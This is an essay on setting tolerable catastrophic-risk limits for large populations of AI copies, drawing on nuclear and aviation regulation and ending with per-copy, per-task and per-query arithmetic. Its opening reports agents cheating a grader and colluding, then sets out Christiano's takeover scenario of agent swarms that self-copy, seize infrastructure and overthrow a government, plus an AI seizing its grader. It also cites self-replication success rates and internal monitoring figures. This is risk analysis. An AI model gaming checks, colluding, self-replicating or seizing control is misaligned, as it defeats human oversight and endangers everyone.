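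These were unauthorised acts in a research setting, and there is no evidence that the cheating agents had a lasting hostile disposition. Resisters outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14, as Drexler and Hanson might hope. But most of the honest agents didn't help, because they noticed nothing, and some agents changed sides, which shows that the number of offenders can grow after the first one. Some of those that switched had seen bad proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. Hammond and colleagues add the risk of collusion, in which agents that are supposed to compete with or check one another cooperate instead.

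### Christiano on takeover by many agents

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In the text he published with Wiblin, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

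The danger he describes comes from large numbers of AI systems. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports him telling an audience that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. They could attack computer networks, manipulate people, create new weapons and take control of robots. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that a system resisting control could also recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

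*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a takeover sequence that Christiano set out in an interview. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and finally overthrow the US government. This takeover needs an enormous k if k counts hostile agents, but a k of only one if it counts incidents, because all the hostile agents descend from a single loss of control. A threshold that assumes copies turn hostile one by one therefore gives no protection against it.

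Christiano has no mathematical model behind his estimates and calls any figure a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects the real chance to be lower because they will take more care. In September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. The change follows recent results in AI mathematics and computer science, along with new evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. These developments are much more relevant to how soon AI systems capable of takeover will exist than to whether they would try to take over or how many of them it would take.

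Readers are most likely to doubt that a contained incident could lead to an uncontrollable one. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that the incidents so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, caused "very small-scale harms". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could escalate, though he thinks it could. In his scenario, an AI with a hard enough task may do best by seizing control of whatever grades its work. To keep that control, it may have to compromise the company and then deal with anyone outside who could undo what it has done. He also lists ways the escalation could end early. For example, the AI might stop once it has its high score, or people might notice in time.

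### Facts that would settle the threshold

The balance between attack and defence matters most for a system that can copy itself. Clark describes an agent that found weaknesses in its environment about 80% of the time, exploited them in about 53% of those cases, and then replicated in 88% with the help of ready-made tools, succeeding fully in about 37% of attempts. Like an infection, such an agent spreads if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. At 37%, three attempts per copy would be enough. Real networks may be much harder to attack than the test environment, and defenders will have agents of their own. But similar measurements would show whether a lone hostile copy tends to die out, in which case k could be large, or to multiply, in which case k is close to one.

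The faster hostile systems act, the less time defenders have to respond. If the systems act over weeks, operators can find most of them one by one, as in the example of copies switched off after seven days. If they act within minutes, operators won't have time to meet and agree on a response, so friendly systems would have to restrain the hostile ones without waiting for people. An assessor could stage incidents and time how long operators take to notice and stop them.

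The share of systems that stay friendly affects how k changes as the population grows. Suppose a million copies can contain four hostile ones but not five. If ten million copies can still contain only four, then at a p of one in a million the risk rises from 0.4% to 97%. If the friendly copies all help with containment, and it now takes 50 hostile ones to overwhelm them, the risk falls below 1 in 10^18. Growth could make the population far more dangerous or far safer. The safer outcome requires that failures stay independent and that the friendly copies notice the hostile ones and can stop them.

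These facts can all change, because each new generation of models changes what attackers and defenders can do. A threshold that was reasonable for last year's systems may be much too high for next year's. Until there is better evidence, an assessor has to allow for several values of k. Suppose she is 90% confident that k is ten and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one. With a million independent copies and a p of one in a million, her overall risk estimate is 6.3%, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that k is one. To lower that estimate to the running example's 1 in 100 without making the copies safer, she would need to be more than 98% sure that one hostile system is not enough.

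## Setting a tolerable level of risk for the whole population

The running example allows a 1 in 100 chance of any catastrophic failure among a million copies in a year. That figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but no regulator has endorsed it. Nuclear and transport regulators have spent decades deciding how much risk people should accept, and their methods give very different answers when a single failure could harm everyone.

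### Fixed limits in nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three bands (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). A risk above an upper level is unacceptable, a risk below a lower level is broadly acceptable, and anything between them is tolerable. ONR distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when possible.

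For accidents at a nuclear site, the upper level for one person's risk of dying from the radiation released is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the lower level is 1 in a million a year. ONR normally considers a hypothetical person with the highest exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two figures "per plant-year", which could suggest the chance that a plant kills anybody at all. That chance can be much higher than one person's risk. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill one in ten of its neighbours at random, each neighbour's risk is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that somebody dies is about ten times higher.

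ONR has separate levels, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, for the total risk of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, whether at once or eventually. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps all these figures but renames the lower level the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. ONR stops pressing for improvements below that level because its inspectors can do more good elsewhere.

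If an AI failure would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. ONR's upper level for individuals would then allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year, or about 1% over a century. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk works reasonably well for a reactor because few people live close to it, but it doesn't account for how many people would die together. The level for 100 or more deaths is stricter, but it is the same for 100 deaths as for 8 billion.

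### Curves for larger death tolls

Some safety regulators use a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency F for accidents that kill N or more people. On the simplest curve, F × N is constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A steeper curve keeps F × N² constant, so the same accident must be a hundred times rarer. The Netherlands has used this steeper curve for sites that handle dangerous substances.

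The nuclear levels for 100 or more deaths give only one point on such a curve. The table extends both kinds of curve from ONR's upper level to 8 billion deaths, a range of nearly eight orders of magnitude. ONR does not make this extrapolation.

| Rule | Highest permitted yearly chance of a failure that kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Upper level for one person's risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper level for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 |
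| Curve with F × N constant | About 1 in 8 trillion |
| Curve with F × N² constant | About 1 in 640 billion billion |

Nobody could show by testing that an AI system meets either of the last two limits. For the worst nuclear accidents, ONR's draft says operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. They must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. In the second case, they must use engineering arguments as well as probabilities.

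The running example is very lenient by these standards. If a "catastrophic failure" means one that kills 100 people or more, its 1 in 100 chance per year is 1,000 times ONR's upper level. Anyone who prefers a stricter target can use it in the calculations instead.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

British law also requires operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The courts have not said how large a disproportion counts as gross. ONR judges each case separately, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, which witnesses suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The duty applies in all three bands, so an operator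 whose risk is broadly acceptable must still adopt any reasonably practicable improvement.

ALARP would be very demanding for a harm that could reach everyone. Suppose extra monitoring would cut the yearly chance of human extinction from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. That would save 8,000 lives a year on average. If the regulator values the prevention of one death at £2 million, the benefit is £16 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse the monitoring only if it cost more than £160 billion a year.

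But ALARP on its own sets no maximum risk, because it depends on which safety measures are available. A developer that had taken every practicable precaution could pass with a 10% chance of catastrophe, if cancelling the project did not count as a precaution. ONR's upper level helps to fill this gap, because ONR considers shutting down any facility whose risk exceeds it. ONR may still let a facility continue if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly but has a plan to reduce it later. This exception matters for old waste stores, which remain hazardous after operations stop. A developer would find it harder to claim the exception for an AI service that it can switch off.

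### Matching what already exists

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (the French initials for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best comparable existing system. ONR similarly requires the reactor designs it reviews to be at least as safe as comparable reactors already operating or under construction.

The principle suits a new railway signalling system that replaces an old one. It is harder to apply to an advanced AI system, because there may be no earlier system with comparable abilities and an established safety record. A new model may also run alongside older ones, so a model exactly as safe as its predecessor can still add to the total risk. If the comparison is with a world without advanced AI, a model that adds any risk of extinction fails unless it reduces that risk elsewhere.

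Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle that lets an organisation accept one risk in return for equal or greater reductions elsewhere. Suppose an AI system saves 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but adds a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone. That chance amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, which is fewer than the lives saved, so the system would pass a test based on average deaths alone. Many people would still reject the exchange on the grounds that no number of lives saved can make up for human extinction.

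### Numerical limits proposed for AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should state the highest probability of a given harm they will accept. They regarded such risk limits as more principled than limits on a model's capabilities, but harder to check reliably. They therefore recommended that developers use risk limits to help set capability limits, but rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

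The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called for AI developers to show that the risk of human extinction is below a numerical limit, much as reactor operators must for the risk of a meltdown. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues have proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly capable AI ends with humans losing control, named after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated in 1942 that an atomic explosion could not set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton's recollection that he would have stopped the project if the chance of such a reaction had been above about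 three in a million.

A Compton constant would be an estimate of risk, so people would still have to decide how high a value to accept. Compton's own figure is a limit, but it applies to a single project. An industry that took that risk every week would face a total risk of about 1 in 6,400 a year. The physicists also had equations for energy gained and lost in the atmosphere, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system acquires its aims.

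Legislators have so far specified the size of a harm more precisely than the probability they will tolerate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian law that defines catastrophic risk partly by its possible contribution to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to set and assess thresholds for such risks. Its definition specifies a size of harm, as ONR's category of 100 or more deaths does, but no probability comparable to ONR's 1 in 100,000.

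Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to define criteria for accepting a risk and to include a safety margin. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the margin must allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. But the Code lets developers choose the level of risk they will accept, and it allows verbal ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numbers. A rating of "low", like a claim of "99.9% safe", means little unless the developer also states the harm and the exposure it covers.

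### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Most leading developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards or a decision not to release a model. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help in building a biological weapon. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop a release or even further development when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that each require stricter security.

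These thresholds are practical because developers can test a capability before anyone is harmed. But a capability is only one part of a risk. A model that finds weaknesses in software may do little damage if only defenders can use it, but a great deal if criminals can use it against hospitals that rarely update their computers. Jackson and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot use capability tests to determine the absolute risk or whether the safeguards are proportionate to it. A model just below a threshold also stays below it whether a developer runs a thousand copies or a billion, even though the population risk may be very different.

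*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that outsiders could measure. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has relaxed its standards. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy, and companies may have revised their policies since.

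### How the total can grow while marginal risk stays small

Developers also use marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list baselines that include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Using a baseline can be legitimate, because withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine.

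Total risk can grow unnoticed when the baseline moves. Suppose a company allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the one before. After 24 releases, the latest model could be almost ten times as risky as the original, even though every release met this limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparison with competitors can have the same effect, since each company's riskier model gives its rivals a more lenient baseline.

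Marginal risk can also mislead when the baseline doesn't change, because reasoning that works for misuse doesn't apply to loss of control. A criminal who can already use one company's model may gain little from another company's equally capable model. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds danger, even if similar models already exist. If ten companies each run a model with the same small, independent chance of escaping, each could truthfully report that its model was no riskier than the others, yet the chance that at least one escapes would be about ten times as high as for a single model.

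Running more copies can raise the total risk even without a new model. If a company goes from one million copies to ten million and the failure rate per copy stays the same, the average number of failures rises tenfold. Comparing one copy with another would show no marginal risk. An assessor can avoid these mistakes by keeping a fixed limit on the total risk and checking every new model and every large increase in use against it.

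### Whether the probabilities are too poorly grounded

A limit on the chance of catastrophe is of little use if nobody can estimate that chance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They argue that no past cases are similar enough. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They also argue that AI risk has no reliable theory comparable to the physical laws used to predict the paths of asteroids.

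Their objection is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly released models, for example, would burden people who may see no good reason to believe the forecast behind it. They do not object to forecasting in general or to private companies using it.

A government can limit the yearly chance of a given catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 without knowing the present chance. The estimate matters when someone has to show that a system meets the limit, and if the developer must do this, a poorly grounded estimate counts against permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a rule amounts to a ban whenever nobody can produce a good estimate. But their principle of legitimacy also applies to developers' estimates, since people who would die in a catastrophe can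 reasonably reject a developer's belief that the risk is small. The disagreement is therefore largely about who should bear the consequences when the risk is uncertain.

Researchers have made some progress on better estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe models that divide a catastrophe into steps, such as how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each stage and how much damage follows. Experts estimate each quantity, and a computer draws many random combinations from their estimates to produce a range for the total. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American nuclear regulators similarly broke a rare accident down into failures of valves, pumps and people, so they did not need a long record of complete accidents.

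This answers part of the objection, mainly for misuse. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, but AI systems operate in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues also report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate them, and that most current models treat their quantities as independent without good reason. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Errors can also compound, so that if experts overestimate each of three successive probabilities tenfold, the result is a thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is still fairly strong for loss of control, where Ziosi and colleagues note a lack of relevant historical data.

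Despite their criticism, governments can act before they have better numbers. ONR itself does not use numerical risk estimates for security threats, because an "intelligent adversary" plans its actions deliberately. It instead considers the state's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable possible targets are, and the harm an attack could do. A hostile AI system that plans around its safeguards resembles a saboteur more than a failing component, so a regulator could restrict what the system can reach and require several separate barriers. The regulator could still use probabilities for failures that are easier to count.

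### Whether an unbounded loss makes every risk intolerable

Another objection is that even if the risk can be given a probability, no positive probability is small enough. If human extinction is an infinite loss, then even a 1 in a trillion chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, and no finite benefit can compensate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite even if its chance were negligible. They respond with the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Those responsible for a system might choose to deploy it once any further reduction in risk would require a grossly disproportionate effort.

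This answer works only if people give the loss a finite value, however large. Under ALARP, a developer compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If the possible loss is infinite, any precaution that lowers its probability prevents infinite harm on average. No finite cost could then be disproportionate, and the developer would have to keep adding precautions without end. If cancelling the system lowered the probability, the same reasoning would require cancellation.

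The premise of infinite loss does not show that developers must avoid every risk, either. Not deploying a system may also leave some chance of extinction, for example if the system would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot rank them. Someone who cares above all about avoiding extinction should choose the option with the lower probability of it. If a system adds a 1 in a million chance of extinction but removes a 2 in a million chance from elsewhere, that person should deploy it. This standard permits some nonzero risks, but it is strict, and developers have an interest in exaggerating how many disasters their systems will prevent.

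The article in Homeland Security Newswire raises the opposite worry that almost any cost of prevention seems tolerable once people take extinction into account, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This is a fair objection to inferring that a disaster is likely because it would be terrible, but not to requiring a lower probability for a worse disaster, as the societal risk curves do.

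### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. In safety engineering, they write, a "risk owner" usually decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A factory owner can do this within legal limits. An AI developer that accepts a small chance of human extinction makes that decision for billions of people who have no contract with it, may get little from its products and would have no legal recourse afterwards.

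Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents, at one per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear guidelines came out of a public process. In his report on the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to individuals and society. HSE first issued them in 1988 and later revised them (HSE 1992). For AI, by contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make or could veto the final decision.

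A public body has a better claim than a company to set the tolerable level of risk because it can hear from the people at risk, publish its reasons and answer to an elected government. An engineer's ability to estimate a risk gives them no special authority to decide whether it is worth accepting. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to take advice from the public or from panels that include the different groups affected. Such panels could also consider people who gain little from AI but share its worst risks.

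Even a national regulator represents only its own country. The people most exposed to a reactor accident usually live under the government that licensed the reactor, but a catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese AI system could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. Requiring unanimous consent would not work, because one person could block a system that would save many lives. An internationally agreed limit on risk would have a stronger claim to legitimacy than one set by any single company or country. It would have to cover the combined risk from all developers, because people everywhere would be exposed to all of them at once.

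## Turning the population target into a requirement for each system

A limit on the combined risk from all AI systems does not tell a developer how safe each copy has to be. To find that out, an assessor can run the compounding formula backwards, by setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to the target P and solving for p, the chance that each of the n copies fails in a year:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) ≈ −ln(1 − P)/n,

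where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is very close for any large population. For small targets, −ln(1 − P) is also almost the same as P (for a target of 1 in 100 it is 0.01005), so the rule is roughly to divide the target by the number of copies.

In the running example, the target is 1 in 100 and there are a million copies, so each copy's chance of catastrophic failure can be at most about one in a hundred million per year. The table gives the limit for other population sizes, and for a stricter target equal to the British nuclear regulator's upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

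| Copies running for a year | Limit per copy, target 1 in 100 | Limit per copy, target 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
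| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

If the specimen assurance's bound of 1 in 100,000 per copy per year applied to catastrophic failures, it would be just strong enough for a thousand copies but a thousand times too weak for a million.

Dividing the target by the number of copies is safe even if failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If copies tend to fail together, though, the resulting requirement may be much stricter than necessary. This section's calculations of a population's risk from the rate per copy assume independent failures, so they need a correction when the systems are copies of one model.

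### Unequal shares

The copies can have different limits, as long as the average number of failures in the whole population stays at or below about −ln(1 − P). Suppose 900,000 of the million copies only answer questions, while the other 100,000 act as agents that can run programs and spend money. An assessor could give each group half of the allowed total. The limit would then be about 1 in 180 million for each question-answering copy and about 1 in 20 million for each agent. This could be sensible if agents are much more expensive to make safer.

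Dividing a limit among developers is more contentious, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which rule to use. If every developer receives the same share, one that runs a thousand copies may run each at a thousand times the risk allowed for each copy run by a rival with a million. If shares depend on the number of copies, a developer gets a larger share of the world's tolerated risk by running more of them.

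### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aircraft regulators have made this kind of division for decades. American rules require catastrophic failures, which usually destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to be "extremely improbable". The phrase means that nobody expects such a failure during the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of one type.

Rushby gives the example of an aircraft type with 100 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If engineers identify ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 failure conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10^-9 per flight hour, or one in a billion.

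At the limit of 10^-9 per hour, each condition occurs an average of 10^7 × 10^-9 = 0.01 times over the life of the fleet, so it has about a 1% chance of occurring. The 100 conditions together occur once on average, and the chance of at least one is 63% if they are independent. "Not expected to occur" therefore describes any particular condition fairly, but not catastrophic failure in general. Reducing the chance of at least one to 1% would require a limit of 10^-11 per hour for each condition.

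*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a different history of the same number. In its account, British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s when setting standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from faults in aircraft systems, which left 10^-7 per hour for all such faults. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic conditions and allowed each a rate of 10^-9 per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure in the same way and adds that European regulators plan to apply it to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas.

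The Concorde derivation starts from the accident rate of the time and doesn't use the size of the fleet. Both derivations assume 100 conditions, though. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its total risk would be ten times as high. Nobody has a reliable list of such conditions for advanced AI, so an assessor could reserve part of the total allowed risk for unknown causes. In the running example, ten known routes to catastrophe might share half the limit, at 1 in 2 billion each per copy per year. But the reserve doesn't make the unknown causes rare, so the assessor would still need some reason to believe that they fit within it.

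### A hundredfold larger fleet

Suppose Rushby's fleet grows from 100 aircraft to 10,000, so that it flies about 10^9 hours in its lifetime. At a rate of 10^-9 per hour, each condition would occur once on average, and the 100 conditions together would occur 100 times on average. Keeping the probability of each condition at the original 1% would require a limit of 10^-11 per hour, which is a hundred times stricter.

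Real fleets have flown more hours than the fleet in the example. The Boeing 787 had flown more than 30 million hours by April 2025, according to ASDNews' *Boeing 787 Dreamliner Fleet Eclipses 1 Billion Passengers* (2025), and the 737 had passed 100 million by January 2000, according to Boeing (2000). If the 737 had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would average ten catastrophic failures over 100 million hours.

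The FAA's current guidance still contains this mismatch. Its verbal definition of "extremely improbable" covers the total operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, so it becomes stricter as the fleet grows. The numerical range, however, is "on the order of" 10^-9 per flight hour or less for a fleet of any size, and a calculated rate up to three times higher can qualify.

The FAA defends keeping the number unchanged on the grounds that aircraft designed with it have been acceptably safe in service. However, the number was only one of several protections. With narrow exceptions, no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the guidance accompanies, added a limit on catastrophes that need only two faults when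 one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The FAA also says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

If an AI developer's only standard were one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a million copies running continuously could meet it and still cause about nine such failures a year, because together they would run for 8.76 billion hours. The running example's target requires a limit of about 1 in 870 billion per copy-hour.

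### Growing populations

If the rate per copy stays constant, each doubling of the population nearly doubles a small population risk. A risk of 1% becomes 1.99% after one doubling and 3.9% after two. Growth slows only once the risk is already large, and after seven doublings the risk is 72%.

AI use has been growing fast enough for this to matter within a few years. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's announced counts of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, doubling about every ten months. If a population of copies grew twelvefold while the failure rate per copy stayed constant, a 1% risk would become 11%.

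Short-term growth affects how often an assessor has to repeat the calculation. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained the last 200 million of those users in two months. At that pace, use would triple between annual reviews. A developer could avoid recalculating between reviews by setting the limit for the largest population it expects before the next one and stopping growth if it reaches that size early.

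Total risk falls if the failure rate falls faster than exposure rises. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% over two decades, while departures rose by more than 20%. The number of fatal accidents a year therefore fell by about half. Airlines and manufacturers could learn from each accident, which would be impossible after an AI failure that caused human extinction.

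### Long periods

Even a population that never grows accumulates risk over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is 63%, and over a long enough period it approaches 100%. The running example's target covers only one year, so meeting it every year would not keep a civilisation safe for long.

Keeping the risk below a fixed level forever requires yearly risks with a bounded sum, like the earlier series 0.01/2^i. A schedule that falls more gently allows a risk of

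0.01/(t × (t + 1))

in year t. The limit is 1 in 200 in the first year, 1 in 600 in the second and 1 in 1,200 in the third. Since 1/(t × (t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), all the intermediate terms cancel when the years are added together. The total over T years is 0.01 × (1 − 1/(T + 1)), which never reaches 1%. The table compares this with two schedules whose sums grow without limit.

| Risk allowed in year t | Year 10 | Year 100 | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Chance as time goes on without end |
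|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01/t | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.1% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01/(t × (t + 1)) | 1 in 11,000 | About 1 in a million | 0.99% | Stays just under 1% |

If the population also grows, the risk limit for each copy has to fall even faster. Suppose a million copies run in the first year and the number doubles every year. The schedule then allows each copy a risk of 1 in 200 million in the first year and about 1 in 5.6 trillion in the tenth, when there are 512 million copies. The developer would have to make each copy 28,000 times safer in nine years by removing about two-thirds of the remaining risk every year. Aviation took two decades to cut its fatal accident rate by about two-thirds. A developer that couldn't keep up would have to run fewer copies or give them less dangerous work.

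### Converting between copies, hours, tasks and queries

Safety limits for different machines use different units, so they cannot be compared directly. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should prove that the remaining risk of a robot or self-driving car is below a stated threshold before they deploy it at scale. The existing thresholds it lists include 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects. A robot that handled an item every ten seconds could meet its threshold and still fail about once every 28 hours, though dropping a parcel is much less serious than crashing an aircraft.

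An assessor can convert a limit to a smaller unit, without changing the population risk it describes, by dividing it by the number of those units in the larger one. In the running example, each copy carries out 10,000 tasks a year, so a limit of 1 in 100 million per copy-year becomes 1 in 1 trillion per task. If each task takes 50 queries to the model, the limit is 1 in 50 trillion per query.

Anthropic has published enough figures to do this for a real population. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions that month, which is at least 45 per agent-hour if they all came from those agents. A separate monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today's *Anthropic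 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two per thousand, so the monitor must have reviewed between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

The table scales these figures up to a year and applies the illustrative target of 1 in 100 to this one population. Anthropic has not adopted such a target.

| Unit of exposure | Approximate number in a year | Highest chance of catastrophe per unit |
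|---|---|---|
| Agent running for a year | 30,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Agent-hour | 260 million | 1 in 26 billion |
| Transcript | 2.6 to 5.2 billion | 1 in 260 to 520 billion |
| Decision | 12 billion | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

A developer could describe the same standard as "one in three million" or "one in a trillion", and the second sounds far safer. Anthropic also reported that its live monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A blocked decision is a much more common event than a catastrophe. If every catastrophe had to start with the kind of decision the monitor blocks, the target would allow at most one in about 25 million of those decisions to end in catastrophe.

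Converting the figures for ChatGPT takes more guesswork, because the number of weekly users doesn't measure exposure. Someone who asks one question in a week counts the same as someone who asks a thousand. Companies also count users differently. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google's figure of a billion people for its Gemini app is monthly, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figure.

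Suppose each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sends 20 queries a week. That comes to about 1.2 trillion queries a year, so a population target of 1 in 100 would allow each query a chance of failure of about 1 in 120 trillion. Aviation software needs a similar limit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that processes ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. The same inverted formula, with inputs in place of copies, gives a limit of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, or 1 in 360 trillion. Whether testing could show that a system meets such a limit is a separate problem.

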